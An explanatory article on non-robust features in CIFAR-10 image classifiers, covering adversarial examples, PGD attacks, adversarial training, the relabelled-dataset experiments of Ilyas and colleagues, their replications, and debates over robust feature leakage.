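# Non-robust features in CIFAR-10 classifiers: signals people cannot perceive, and whether they generalise

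## What are non-robust features, and what does it mean for them to generalise?

A non-robust feature is a pattern in an image that helps a classifier predict the image's label, but that a small, well-chosen change to the image can erase or reverse. An image classifier here is a neural network that takes in a picture's pixel values and returns a class such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny alterations, often too faint for a person to notice, can make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer. Many attributed this to a defect, such as overfitting to the training images or an oddity of high-dimensional spaces. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that the alterations work because classifiers rely on faint patterns that do predict the labels but that people do not use.

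Much of the evidence for and against this proposal comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. If the proposal is right, part of a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from signals that nobody looking at the pictures would notice. It then matters a great deal whether those signals occur only in this collection or in pictures of cats and trucks generally.

### The dataset

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a classifier receives each image as 3,072 numbers. There are ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) with 6,000 images each. The dataset's home page, Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, gives the standard split as 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class. Researchers train a network on the training images and measure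 its accuracy on the test images, which are kept out of training.

The CIFAR-10 images come from a larger pool called Tiny Images, which researchers at MIT and NYU assembled over six months. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes how they searched the web for every non-abstract English noun in WordNet, a lexical database, using several search engines, including Google, Flickr and Altavista. They kept roughly the first 3,000 results for each noun and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, which gave 80 million images. The search term served as a very unreliable label for each image.

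Krizhevsky and his colleagues therefore paid students by the hour to remove mislabelled images. Each student took one class and checked the pictures found under its name and under narrower terms, such as "cargo ship" and "frigate" for ship. Students kept a picture if the class name was a likely answer to the question "What is in this picture?", it looked like a photograph, and it showed only one prominent object of the class. Unusual viewpoints and partly hidden objects were allowed. According to the instruction sheet, wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out. Krizhevsky's team then checked every label, removed duplicates (including near-copies such as re-saved JPEGs) and randomly chose 5,000 images per class for training.

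The labels thus record what a person sees in the picture at a glance, which makes it more surprising if a network reaches the same labels using other signals. Because the split is random, the training and test sets share any quirks that the search engines, photographers or shrinking software left in the images.

### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies it. They used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer, and they found one that was hard to see for every network and sample they tried. Random noise does far less damage. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) made MNIST's handwritten digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still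 51%. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced it to 0%. Some of the altered digits also fooled networks trained on entirely different images. This effect, called transfer, was an early hint that the cause lies partly in the data and not only in how one network happened to be trained. The cause is still debated, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes earlier theoretical work as "some attempts to explain the phenomenon".

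A change counts as small if it stays within a limit called the perturbation budget, written ε. Its size is usually measured in one of two ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any of the image's 3,072 numbers. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Ilyas and colleagues allow an L2 change of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, that changes each number by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 steps in a standard digital image, though an attacker may also concentrate it on a few pixels. The other common choice is an L∞ budget of 8 of those steps. Changing every number by that much gives an L2 norm of about 1.7, more than three times the budget of Ilyas and colleagues, so accuracies measured under the two budgets are not comparable.

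The standard way to find an adversarial example within the budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It extends a one-step method from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker computes how the network's error (its loss, L) would respond to a change in each pixel value, moves every value a small step α in the direction that raises the error, pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed outside, and repeats:

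x_next = Π( x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)) )

Here y is the correct label, ∇L is the list of sensitivities, and Π is the pulling-back step. To steer the network towards a particular wrong class, the attacker lowers the error for that class instead. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst possible change, so a network's accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on its accuracy against that change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give some reason to think that the bound is fairly tight. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final error values were close together, with no outliers.

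Mądry and colleagues also turned the attack into a training method. In adversarial training, PGD first alters each batch of training images to do as much harm as possible, and the network then learns to label the altered images correctly. In symbols, training looks for the network settings θ that minimise the average of the worst-case error:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

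A network trained this way is a robust classifier, as against a standard classifier that has learned only from unaltered images. Robustness costs some ordinary accuracy. In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, a standard classifier got 95.25% of the CIFAR-10 test set right, 4.49% under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25, and nothing at all with a budget of 0.5. Their robust classifier scored 90.83%, 82.48% and 70.90%. Under the wider L∞ budget of 8, the robust network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under attack. (These are the figures of 2017 and 2019, not current records.)

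### The definitions

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for two classes, with a label y that is either +1 or −1, and say they extend easily to more classes. A feature is any function f that takes an image x and returns a number. It could measure how furry the image looks, or something we have no word for. For convenience, they scale every feature to have mean zero and variance one over D, the distribution from which images and labels are drawn.

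A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the correct label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the correlation survives the worst allowed change:

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Δ(x) is the set of allowed changes to the image x, such as all changes with an L2 norm of at most 0.5, and "inf" (infimum) is the lowest value these changes can produce. The infimum is taken inside the average, so the adversary can choose a different change for each image.

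A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero and the second for no γ ≥ 0. The worst-case average must therefore fall below zero, so it is not enough for an attacker to weaken the feature. A classifier that followed the feature under attack would then do worse than if it ignored the feature.

The same feature f can be robust at a perturbation budget of ε = 0.25 and non-robust at ε = 0.5. It can also be useful under one data distribution and useless under another.

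To explain why networks learn non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as a weighted sum of features followed by a yes-or-no decision (in a deep network, the features are the numbers in the last layer before the output). Standard training adjusts the weights to reduce error on unaltered images. A useful feature lowers that error even if it is fragile, so training does not favour ears and tails over anything else that predicts the label. Adversarial training does penalise fragility. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their formal definition is looser than the idea behind it, because it also admits a feature made by adding a useless fragile signal to a useful robust one. Critics have raised related objections.

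### A worked example

Changes too small to matter in any one pixel can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a classifier that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m and an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by ε·m·n. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input stays the same, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs.

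Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built an artificial dataset in which this can be seen directly. The version below uses their model with 3,072 inputs, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each input is ηy plus independent random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The constant η is 2/√3072, or about 0.036, so the label's effect on each input is tiny compared with the noise. Guessing the label from the sign of a single input succeeds 51.4% of the time.

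The average of all 3,072 inputs still has a mean of 0.036 on the side of the label, but averaging shrinks the noise by a factor of √3072, to 0.018. The mean is therefore two standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average gives the right label 97.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts every input by 2η, or about 0.072, against the label moves the mean to 0.036 on the wrong side. The average is then right 2.3% of the time, though each input has moved by only about a fourteenth of the standard deviation of its noise. If the attacker chose the direction of each shift at random, the shifts would nearly cancel and accuracy would stay at 97.7%, which is why random noise is a poor attack.

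With the average scaled to variance one, the two definitions apply directly:

| Largest allowed shift per input | Accuracy of the average under the worst shift | Worst-case average of y · f | Status of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 0.89 | useful |
| 0.018 (half of η) | 84.1% | 0.45 | robust |
| 0.036 (η) | 50.0% | 0 | neither |
| 0.072 (2η) | 2.3% | −0.89 | non-robust |

Tsipras and colleagues themselves take η to be at least 3/√d, where d is the number of weak inputs, which puts the two accuracies above 99% and below 1%. They also add one strong input, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise, and which small shifts cannot flip. A classifier that uses only the strong input scores 95% with or without an attacker. To score higher, a classifier must also use the weak inputs. They prove that any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most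 19% accuracy when an attacker can shift each input by up to 2η.

Researchers dispute how much of this carries over to photographs. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the shift by 2η does not produce proper adversarial examples under its definition. The shifted weak inputs have exactly the distribution of the other class, so the original label may no longer be correct. People can check the label of an altered CIFAR-10 picture by looking at it, and they still see the original class, but the artificial data allow no such check. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues more broadly that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification, because pictures of different classes that lie very close together are too rare to turn up in the test sets. Non-robust features can exist even without an unavoidable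 trade-off, since Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar artificial problem in which standard training picks up non-robust features although a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists.

The example is also more favourable to averaging than real images are. Its noise is independent from input to input, whereas Krizhevsky found that neighbouring pixels in Tiny Images correlate strongly, so variation in one pixel does not cancel against variation in the next. And because the example's inputs have a standard deviation of 1, its 0.072 is not a limit on how much a pixel may change. The example still shows that many weak signals can add up to a strong prediction, and that small, coordinated changes to the inputs can reverse it.

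### Imperceptible and non-robust are different properties

Both definitions refer to a set of allowed changes, Δ, but not to a human observer. Human perception matters only when a researcher decides what to put in the set. Goodfellow and colleagues justified a very small L∞ budget by noting that an 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes below that precision. That argument doesn't cover the budget of 8/255, which is eight times as large. Mądry and colleagues say that they choose the set to capture perceptual similarity and leave better measures of similarity to future research. Tsipras and colleagues say that the right set depends on the domain.

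A budget can allow changes that people notice and exclude changes that they don't. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any picture into a uniform grey. Under that budget no feature is robust, even if everyone can see it. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel makes little difference to a person, but it changes pixel values at every sharp edge by far more than the usual budgets allow. A feature could therefore be robust under an L2 budget of 0.5 and still fail under a shift that nobody notices.

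A non-robust feature may also be perceptible even when the edit that exploits it is invisible. The budget limits the size of the edit, but the feature may be much stronger in an unedited photograph. Suppose a network recognises cats partly by a fine texture in the fur. A trace of that texture added to a picture of a truck might be too faint to see but still enough to change the network's prediction, while anyone who looks closely at an actual cat picture could see the texture.

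Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". The definitions do not imply that brittle features are incomprehensible. This may well be true of many of the features that CIFAR-10 classifiers use, but showing it takes experiments with people. Until then, the link between non-robust and imperceptible is an assumption.

### Three claims inside "it generalises"

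A useful feature is defined as one that correlates with the label over the whole distribution D, including images that no network has trained on. In this sense, useful features generalise by definition, and a pattern that matches the training labels by luck is not useful. The definition is of limited help in practice because researchers have only CIFAR-10's 60,000 images, not the whole of D. When they say that a non-robust feature generalises, they can mean three different things.

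In the weakest sense, a feature generalises if it predicts labels on the test set. Most experiments measure this, including those in which Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on relabelled images. Passing this test rules out the possibility that the network has merely memorised accidents of the training images. Sampling error is also small, since with 10,000 test images the standard error on an accuracy of 95% is about 0.2 percentage points. But the training and test images were randomly split from the same collection, so a feature that exists only because of a quirk in that collection can also pass.

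A stronger claim is same-source generalisation, which means that the feature still works on new images gathered by the same procedure. This could fail even if the first claim holds, for example if years of adjusting networks to score well on the same 10,000 test images had inflated their scores. Checking it requires new images, such as CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 that other researchers collected by following Krizhevsky's steps. The original pool, Tiny Images, is a questionable source for any further set because it was retracted over the sensitive information that such collections may contain, as UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page notes.

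The strongest claim is that a feature generalises beyond the source, meaning that it predicts the label on pictures of the same ten classes that someone collected or processed differently, with other cameras, websites or image-shrinking software. Suppose that many of the ship photographs on the web before 2009 came from a few agencies whose compression software left a faint grid. The grid would predict "ship" on the test set and on new images from the same searches, but not on photographs from a present-day phone. By the definitions above, it would still be a useful feature of CIFAR-10, and it would be non-robust if a small change could reverse it.

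The phrase "the true data distribution" blurs the distinction between the last two claims. It may mean the images that Krizhevsky's procedure would have produced if it had continued indefinitely, or it may mean pictures of airplanes, cats and ships in general. Ilyas and colleagues write D for the distribution in their definitions and also for the CIFAR-10 test set when they report accuracies. This shorthand is common in the field and harmless for the weakest claim. But a reader who learns that non-robust features are real properties of the data distribution can easily take this as a claim about pictures in general, which accuracy on the test set cannot establish. For images from another source, E[y · f(x)] has a different value, which can be zero or negative even without an adversarial attack.

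## Can a classifier learn the classes from changes that people do not notice?

If non-robust features predict the labels, a network should be able to learn to recognise cats and trucks from those features alone. This is hard to test directly because nobody can remove the ears, wheels and outlines from a photograph and leave only the faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues instead kept the visible content of CIFAR-10's training images, gave the images new labels that did not match it, and used adversarial changes to add faint patterns that did match the new labels. A network trained on one version of these images classified 63.3% of the ordinary test set correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

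### Making the relabelled sets

The procedure starts with a standard classifier trained on the 50,000 original images. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a common image network with 50 layers. For each training image x, they choose a target class t and search for a nearby image that the classifier labels as t:

x_adv = the image x′ with the lowest L(x′, t) such that ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ 0.5

PGD searches in 100 steps, each of length 0.1. Because the budget is an L2 distance, each step follows the full gradient, not only its signs.

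The researchers then add the altered image to a new training set with t as its label. They train a new network on these altered images alone, using standard training, and measure its accuracy on the 10,000 unaltered test images with their true labels.

Ilyas and colleagues made two such sets. For the randomly relabelled set, D_rand, they drew each target at random from all ten classes. For the shifted-label set, D_det, they used the next class in CIFAR-10's alphabetical list, so every airplane is labelled "automobile" and every truck, the last class, is labelled "airplane".

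### One picture of a dog

Suppose a photograph of a dog is randomly assigned the target class "cat". The standard classifier labels the original picture "dog" and the altered one "cat", although people still see a dog in the altered picture. Ilyas and colleagues describe the altered images as nearly indistinguishable from the originals.

The dog joins about 5,000 other images labelled "cat" in D_rand. Because the targets are random, this group contains roughly 500 pictures from each of the ten classes. Whiskers and pointed ears are about as common in it as in the group labelled "truck", so the new network can learn almost nothing from them about what people mean by a cat. It could memorise the label of every picture, but that would not help with test images. However, PGD has changed all the images labelled "cat" in ways that raise the standard classifier's score for "cat".

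How well the new network does on the test set depends on what the changes consist of. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues describe two possibilities. The first is that the standard classifier gives a large weight to some quantity f(x) that has no connection with cats in natural photographs. PGD could then make it classify any picture as a cat by raising f(x). A new network trained on these pictures would learn that a high f(x) means "cat", and its accuracy on the test set would be no better than chance, which is 10%. The second is that f(x) tends to be higher in photographs of cats, so what the network learns from an altered picture of a dog also helps it to recognise cats. Since the test set contains no altered pictures, accuracy well above 10% suggests that ordinary photographs contain some of the patterns that PGD adds.

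### Why shifted labels make a harder test

In D_det, every dog, including ours, gets the label "frog", and only altered birds get the label "cat". A network could therefore fit the training images very well by recognising dogs from their visible shape and calling them "frog". On the test set this strategy would score close to zero, much worse than guessing. In D_rand, by contrast, the visible content is merely uninformative about the label.

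Take two classes again, with the definitions of the previous section, so that y and t are each +1 or −1. In D_rand, t is independent of y, so t · f(x) averages zero for any feature f of the original images. A small change towards t can raise that average slightly above zero even when f is a robust feature, which lets a little visible information leak into the labels. In D_det with two classes, the new label is always the opposite of the old one, so t = −y. If f is γ-robustly useful, the average of y · f(x + δ) is at least γ whatever changes PGD makes within the budget, so the average of t · f(x + δ) is at most −γ. No allowed change can therefore make a robust feature agree with the shifted label on average, and a network that relies on such a feature learns to associate it with the wrong class.

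Ilyas and colleagues wanted every useful non-robust feature in D_det to correlate positively with the new label, and every robust feature to correlate negatively with it. They could only approximate this because they had no list of features and had to rely on a trained classifier to find the changes.

### Results

As a control, they repeated the procedure with a robust classifier instead of the standard one. Small changes rarely alter a robust classifier's prediction, so the resulting images should contain few fragile patterns that match the new labels. They also scored the networks trained on D_det against the true test labels and against test labels shifted by one class. A high score on the shifted labels means that the network has learned to recognise the visible content but gives it the wrong labels.

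| Training set | Classifier used to alter the images | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 | none | 95.3% | not reported |
| D_rand | standard | 63.3% | not reported |
| D_rand | robust | 25.2% | not reported |
| D_det | standard | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| D_det | robust | 5.8% | 65.5% |

The most informative result is the 43.7% test accuracy for D_det. The network could have learned to predict its training labels from shapes, but those shapes would have led to wrong answers on the test set. It still gave the true class more than four times as often as chance would, and 2.7 times as often as the shifted class. The visible content did have some influence, since about 16% of the network's answers matched the shifted label, compared with the 6% or so expected if its errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes.

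In the control for D_det, where the changes came from a robust classifier, the network gave most test images the shifted label and scored below chance under the true labels. Both versions of D_det start from the same photographs and use the same labels, so the difference must come from the changes. The network trained on the control for D_rand still reached 25.2%, probably because of the leakage just described.

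These scores were measured at the end of training, when accuracy on the robust-classifier versions had already been falling. Researchers normally stop training when accuracy on held-out data peaks, but held-out data from D_rand or D_det also have altered images and new labels, so researchers cannot use them to tell when accuracy on the true classes peaks.

Ilyas and colleagues found the same effect on larger photographs. They used Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet classes that they merged into nine groups, and limited the changes to each image to an L2 norm of 3. Training on D_rand gave 87.9% accuracy, and training on D_det gave 64.4%.

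The formal definition also covers mixed features, which combine a useful robust feature with a useful fragile signal, but these cannot explain the 43.7% obtained with D_det. PGD would reverse only the fragile part, and the robust part would still match the original class. Engstrom and colleagues point out that a network trained on D_det would then associate the robust part with the wrong label and fail on the test set.

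### Enough to learn from is not the same as relied upon

The experiments show that the added patterns are enough for a classifier to reach accuracy far above chance. They do not measure how much an ordinary classifier depends on such patterns when it labels ordinary photographs, so 63.3% cannot be read as the part of the usual 95.3% accuracy that comes from them.

A classifier trained on the original data might use both shapes and faint patterns, or mostly shapes, even if a network can learn the classes from the patterns when shapes don't help. The patterns in D_rand and D_det may be much more consistent than anything in an unaltered photograph, because PGD altered every training image for up to 100 steps solely to make the classifier answer t. In the original data, shapes and faint patterns also indicate the same class, whereas shapes are little help in predicting the labels in D_rand and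 are paired with the wrong classes in D_det.

A classifier might exceed 63.3% accuracy using fragile patterns alone. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, note that a network trained on altered images is tested on a different kind of image, and that adversarial changes may use only some of the available features. PGD needs only enough of them to change one classifier's answer, so a natural cat photograph might contain many other fragile patterns that PGD did not use.

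Engstrom and colleagues accept limits of this kind. They say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset alone causes them. Some architectures might be unable to learn the features.

### Rebuilding images from a classifier's activations

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to separate the two kinds of feature by rebuilding the training images. They work with a network's activations in the last layer before the output, a list of numbers written g(x). To rebuild an image x with label y, they pick another training image at random, without regard to its class, and change it step by step until its activations are close to those of x:

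x_r = the image z that minimises ‖g(z) − g(x)‖₂, starting from the random image

The search takes 1,000 steps of length 0.1 and keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The rebuilt image gets the label y. The rebuilt images form the robust set, D_R, if g comes from a robust classifier, and the non-robust set, D_NR, if g comes from a standard classifier.

Suppose x is a dog and the random starting image is a ship. In D_R, the search produces an image that looks like a dog, because robust activations are hard to change without changing the visible picture. In D_NR, the image still looks mostly like the ship but has the label "dog". The researchers chose the starting image without regard to the label so that leftover content, such as the ship's hull and funnel, would not predict "dog" across the whole set. This works only if the search leaves features outside g largely unchanged, which Ilyas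 and colleagues assume.

They then trained new networks on each set in the standard way and attacked the networks on the ordinary test set. The two right-hand columns give accuracy under attack with L2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5.

| Training images and method | Unaltered | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
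| D_NR, standard training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| D_R, standard training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

The network trained on D_NR learned the classes well, even though the visible content of its training pictures is mostly unrelated to their labels. It reached 87.68%, much higher than the 63.3% from D_rand, probably for two reasons. The search for D_NR has no perturbation budget, so it can change the image as much as it needs to match the activations. It also copies all the activations from a particular dog image, whereas PGD only has to make the classifier answer "cat".

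D_NR is weaker evidence about imperceptible signals than D_det, because a standard classifier presumably uses some robust features alongside the non-robust ones, and the search copies whatever the classifier uses. Some useful features in the "non-robust set" may therefore be robust, despite its name. D_det is a better test of imperceptible signals because its changes are limited and the visible content is misleading.

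A network trained on D_R by the standard method, with no attacks during training, kept 48.20% accuracy under attacks with a budget of 0.25, compared with 4.49% for a network trained the same way on the original images. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that ingredients of standard training, such as the optimiser or the ResNet design, cannot entirely explain adversarial examples, because all of these were present when the network learned from D_R. At least part of the cause is in the training images.

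To check these figures, Ilyas and colleagues also tried up to 2,500 PGD steps and a different loss function, and accuracy levelled off at about 48%. They then looked into why it was not higher. With a budget of 0.25, a network trained on D_R kept 77.33% accuracy on its own training images, 62.49% on test images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.27% on ordinary test images. So some of the robustness is lost on unseen images, and some more is lost when those images have not been rebuilt.

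The starting image affects the results for D_NR. When Ilyas and colleagues started from random noise and ran the search for 10,000 steps, training on D_R gave nearly the same accuracy as before (84.10%), but training on D_NR gave only 45.60%. They suggest that the noise-based images differ too much from real photographs. A network can apparently learn fragile patterns more easily, or apply them more successfully to test images, when the patterns appear on top of real photographs.

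Crawford and colleagues offer another explanation for why training on D_R gives only limited robustness. They rebuilt the images again, this time using activations from a network trained on D_R. Like the images in D_NR, the results resembled their starting pictures rather than their labelled classes. The network had apparently gone back to using fragile features. On this account, robust features are partly built from fragile ones, so a training set made from a robust classifier still contains fragile signals, and nothing in standard training discourages their use. The evidence is a visual comparison of sample images and a set of attacks on the network, most of which worked by changing features that other networks share.

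### Learning and transfer go together

Useful non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on pictures from the same distribution are likely to learn many of the same features, and a change that reverses one of these features affects every network that uses it.

The changes in D_det exploit the features of one ResNet-50. Ilyas and colleagues reasoned that if another architecture (a different arrangement of layers) learns a lot from D_det, it must be good at picking up those features. They predicted that ordinary classifiers with that architecture would be easy to fool with adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. To test this, they trained five architectures on D_det and recorded their test accuracy. They also trained all five normally and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled them. The architectures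 that learned more from D_det were fooled more often. The same was true when they counted an attack as successful only if the other network gave the exact class that the attacker had aimed for.

Five architectures is a small sample, and all the adversarial examples came from one kind of network. Perhaps architectures similar to a ResNet-50 share its weaknesses for reasons unrelated to useful features, and therefore do well on both measures.

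Crawford and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they prevented transfer deliberately and then observed what happened to learning. They trained several copies of a network from different random starting weights and attacked one of them. Their attack lowers the sum of two errors:

L(attacked network, t) + L(average of the other copies, y)

The attacked network's prediction thus moves towards the target class, while the other copies still predict the original class. A new network trained on images altered in this way reached 11.3% accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with shifted ones. With ordinary adversarial changes, the same researchers obtained 62.0% and 33.4%. The new network therefore learned almost nothing about the classes from changes that worked on only one network. The method comes from Nakkiran (2019), who argues in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that some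 adversarial examples exploit only quirks of a single classifier. Engstrom and colleagues added Nakkiran's images to the plot of the five architectures and found that they fell on the same trend line.

### Replications and a reversed experiment

Other researchers have repeated the relabelling experiments several times, first as part of a discussion organised by Distill, an online machine-learning journal. According to Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, each wrote their own implementation and reproduced the effect, and no participant reported a failed attempt. Goh reproduced both D_rand and D_det with L2 changes. Nakkiran reproduced D_det with L2 and L∞ changes, and found that the effect persisted across many variations in the set-up.

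Crawford and colleagues repeated all four constructions, also with a ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test set.

| Training set | Ilyas and colleagues | Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| D_rand | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| D_det | 43.7% | 33.4% |
| D_NR | 87.7% | 81.5% |
| D_R | 85.4% | 84.5% |

The figures for D_rand and D_R are nearly the same. The result for D_det is ten percentage points lower but still more than three times chance. D_det may be more sensitive to details of training because it contains two competing signals, and a small advantage for the visible one lowers accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues trained on D_det without the random cropping and flipping that many researchers use to vary their training images. Crawford and colleagues usually apply both, along with small rotations and colour changes, and these might disturb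 faint patterns more than shapes.

The robustness figures agree in direction. When Crawford and colleagues attacked their networks with an L∞ budget of 3/255, the network trained on D_R kept 42.2% accuracy, compared with 3.4% for the one trained on D_NR. At 8/255, both fell to 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Training on D_R therefore gives some protection against small changes but practically none against the larger ones commonly used in the field.

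In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) wanted to make published images useless for training, so that companies could release users' photographs without helping others to build classifiers from them. They altered the CIFAR-10 training images with 250 steps of PGD under an L∞ limit of 8/255, using a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of the ResNet-50). In the main version, PGD pushed each image away from its own class rather than towards a chosen target class.

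In one test, Fowl and colleagues replaced each label with the wrong class that the ResNet-18 gave the altered image. New networks of five architectures then scored between 74.3% and 79.0% on the unaltered test set. These scores are higher than the 63.3% that Ilyas and colleagues reported, but Fowl and colleagues allowed an L2 change more than three times as large, and their wrong classes were not random. They acknowledge that larger changes make the images look less like the originals.

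Their main experiment reverses the relabelling. An altered image of a dog keeps its correct label, "dog", although it now contains patterns that a standard classifier associates with, say, a cat. To a person, every label in this training set matches its picture. Yet a new ResNet-18 trained on it scored 6.25% on the test set, worse than guessing. It labelled 99.99% of the altered training images correctly, but only 6.16% of the same images without the alterations. Random noise within the same budget did hardly any damage, leaving accuracy at 90.52%. Changes made with a robust classifier left it at 81.79%.

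According to Fowl and colleagues, accuracy collapses because the network learns from the altered dogs that cat patterns mean "dog". It then labels unaltered cats "dog" because they contain those patterns. To check this, they made a version in which PGD moved each class towards a fixed target class, and the networks trained on it confused exactly the expected pairs. This is striking because the visible content still matched the labels, so the networks could have scored well by using it. But as with D_det, PGD had made the faint patterns unusually strong and regular, so the result does not show how much weight a network gives them in unaltered photographs.

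Fowl and colleagues also removed every picture of a cat from a relabelled training set. Each altered image in that set was labelled with the class three places down the list, so only altered airplanes had the label "cat". The trained network could still recognise unaltered cats in the test set, but it failed on frogs. PGD had moved only the cats towards "frog", so removing them left no training image with that label. The network tended to call frogs "truck", the label that the altered frogs had carried. It had evidently learned the visible appearance of frogs as well, and relied on it when it had no faint patterns for the class.

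In another control, Fowl and colleagues trained networks on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, labelled with the CIFAR-10 classes predicted by the classifier they had used to alter images. These networks scored between 30.2% and 40.7% on the CIFAR-10 test set. The researchers emphasise that this is far below the 74% to 79% from altered CIFAR-10 images, and infer that the altered images do contain useful features. But it is also three to four times chance, although the photographs show no animals or vehicles. Some of the accuracy in experiments of this type may therefore come from the classifier that supplies the labels.

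## Does that accuracy come from the images or from the classifier that altered them?

Ilyas and colleagues made each relabelled set with a classifier that had already learned from 50,000 correctly labelled photographs. Some of what the classifier had learned could have reached the new network without non-robust features. Critics suggested that PGD might have added faint traces of ordinary visible features to the images, or that the relabelled images might have given the new network enough information to copy the old one, whatever features the old one used.

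### Faint traces of visible features

A small change cannot turn a dog into a cat, but it might make the dog very slightly more cat-like in ways that people would recognise if the change were stronger. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature f that equals 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and an attacker who can shift f by 0.1. Such a feature is clearly robust. With random labels, half the cats get the label "dog" and half the dogs get the label "cat", so f is unrelated to the labels at first. PGD then shifts f towards whichever label the picture received:

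| Picture | Label | f after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | "cat" | 1.1 |
| Dog | "cat" | −0.9 |
| Cat | "dog" | 0.9 |
| Dog | "dog" | −1.1 |

Images labelled "cat" now have an average f of 0.1, and those labelled "dog" average −0.1. A network can learn from this small difference that a higher f means "cat". On unaltered test images, where f is always 1 or −1, that rule is right every time. So a weak trace of a robust feature in the training images can produce high accuracy on the test set. Researchers call this robust feature leakage.

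Shifted labels prevent leakage in this example, because the network would learn the rule backwards and get every test image wrong.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much of the accuracy could come from leakage. Goh first trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10. For each of the ten classes, the classifier multiplies an image's 3,072 pixel values by a list of weights w and adds the results, which gives ten features of the form f(x) = w·x. The robustness of linear features can be proved without using PGD to search for the worst change, because an L2 change of size ε can lower w·x by at most ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. Goh required each feature to keep a worst-case correlation of at least zero with one of the classes under L2 changes of size up to 0.25. The features also met an alternative criterion, which required the classifier's prediction to be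 provably constant under the same changes for at least 80% of test images.

Goh then trained new linear classifiers on the relabelled sets, giving them only these ten numbers for each image. The one trained on D_rand scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so leakage did occur there. The one trained on D_det scored 6.81%, so the robust features in that set led to a score below the 10% expected from guessing.

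Goh compares the 23.5% from the ten features with a total of 88%, which seems to be the wrong figure. Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for D_rand on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet. Goh tested on CIFAR-10, and Goh's 44% total for D_det matches the CIFAR-10 result, so the 88% probably comes from the Restricted ImageNet column of the same table. Guessing would give 10%, and 23.5% is about a quarter of the way from there to 63.3%, but only about a sixth of the way to 88%. Ilyas and colleagues call the leaked accuracy small, while Goh calls it non-trivial.

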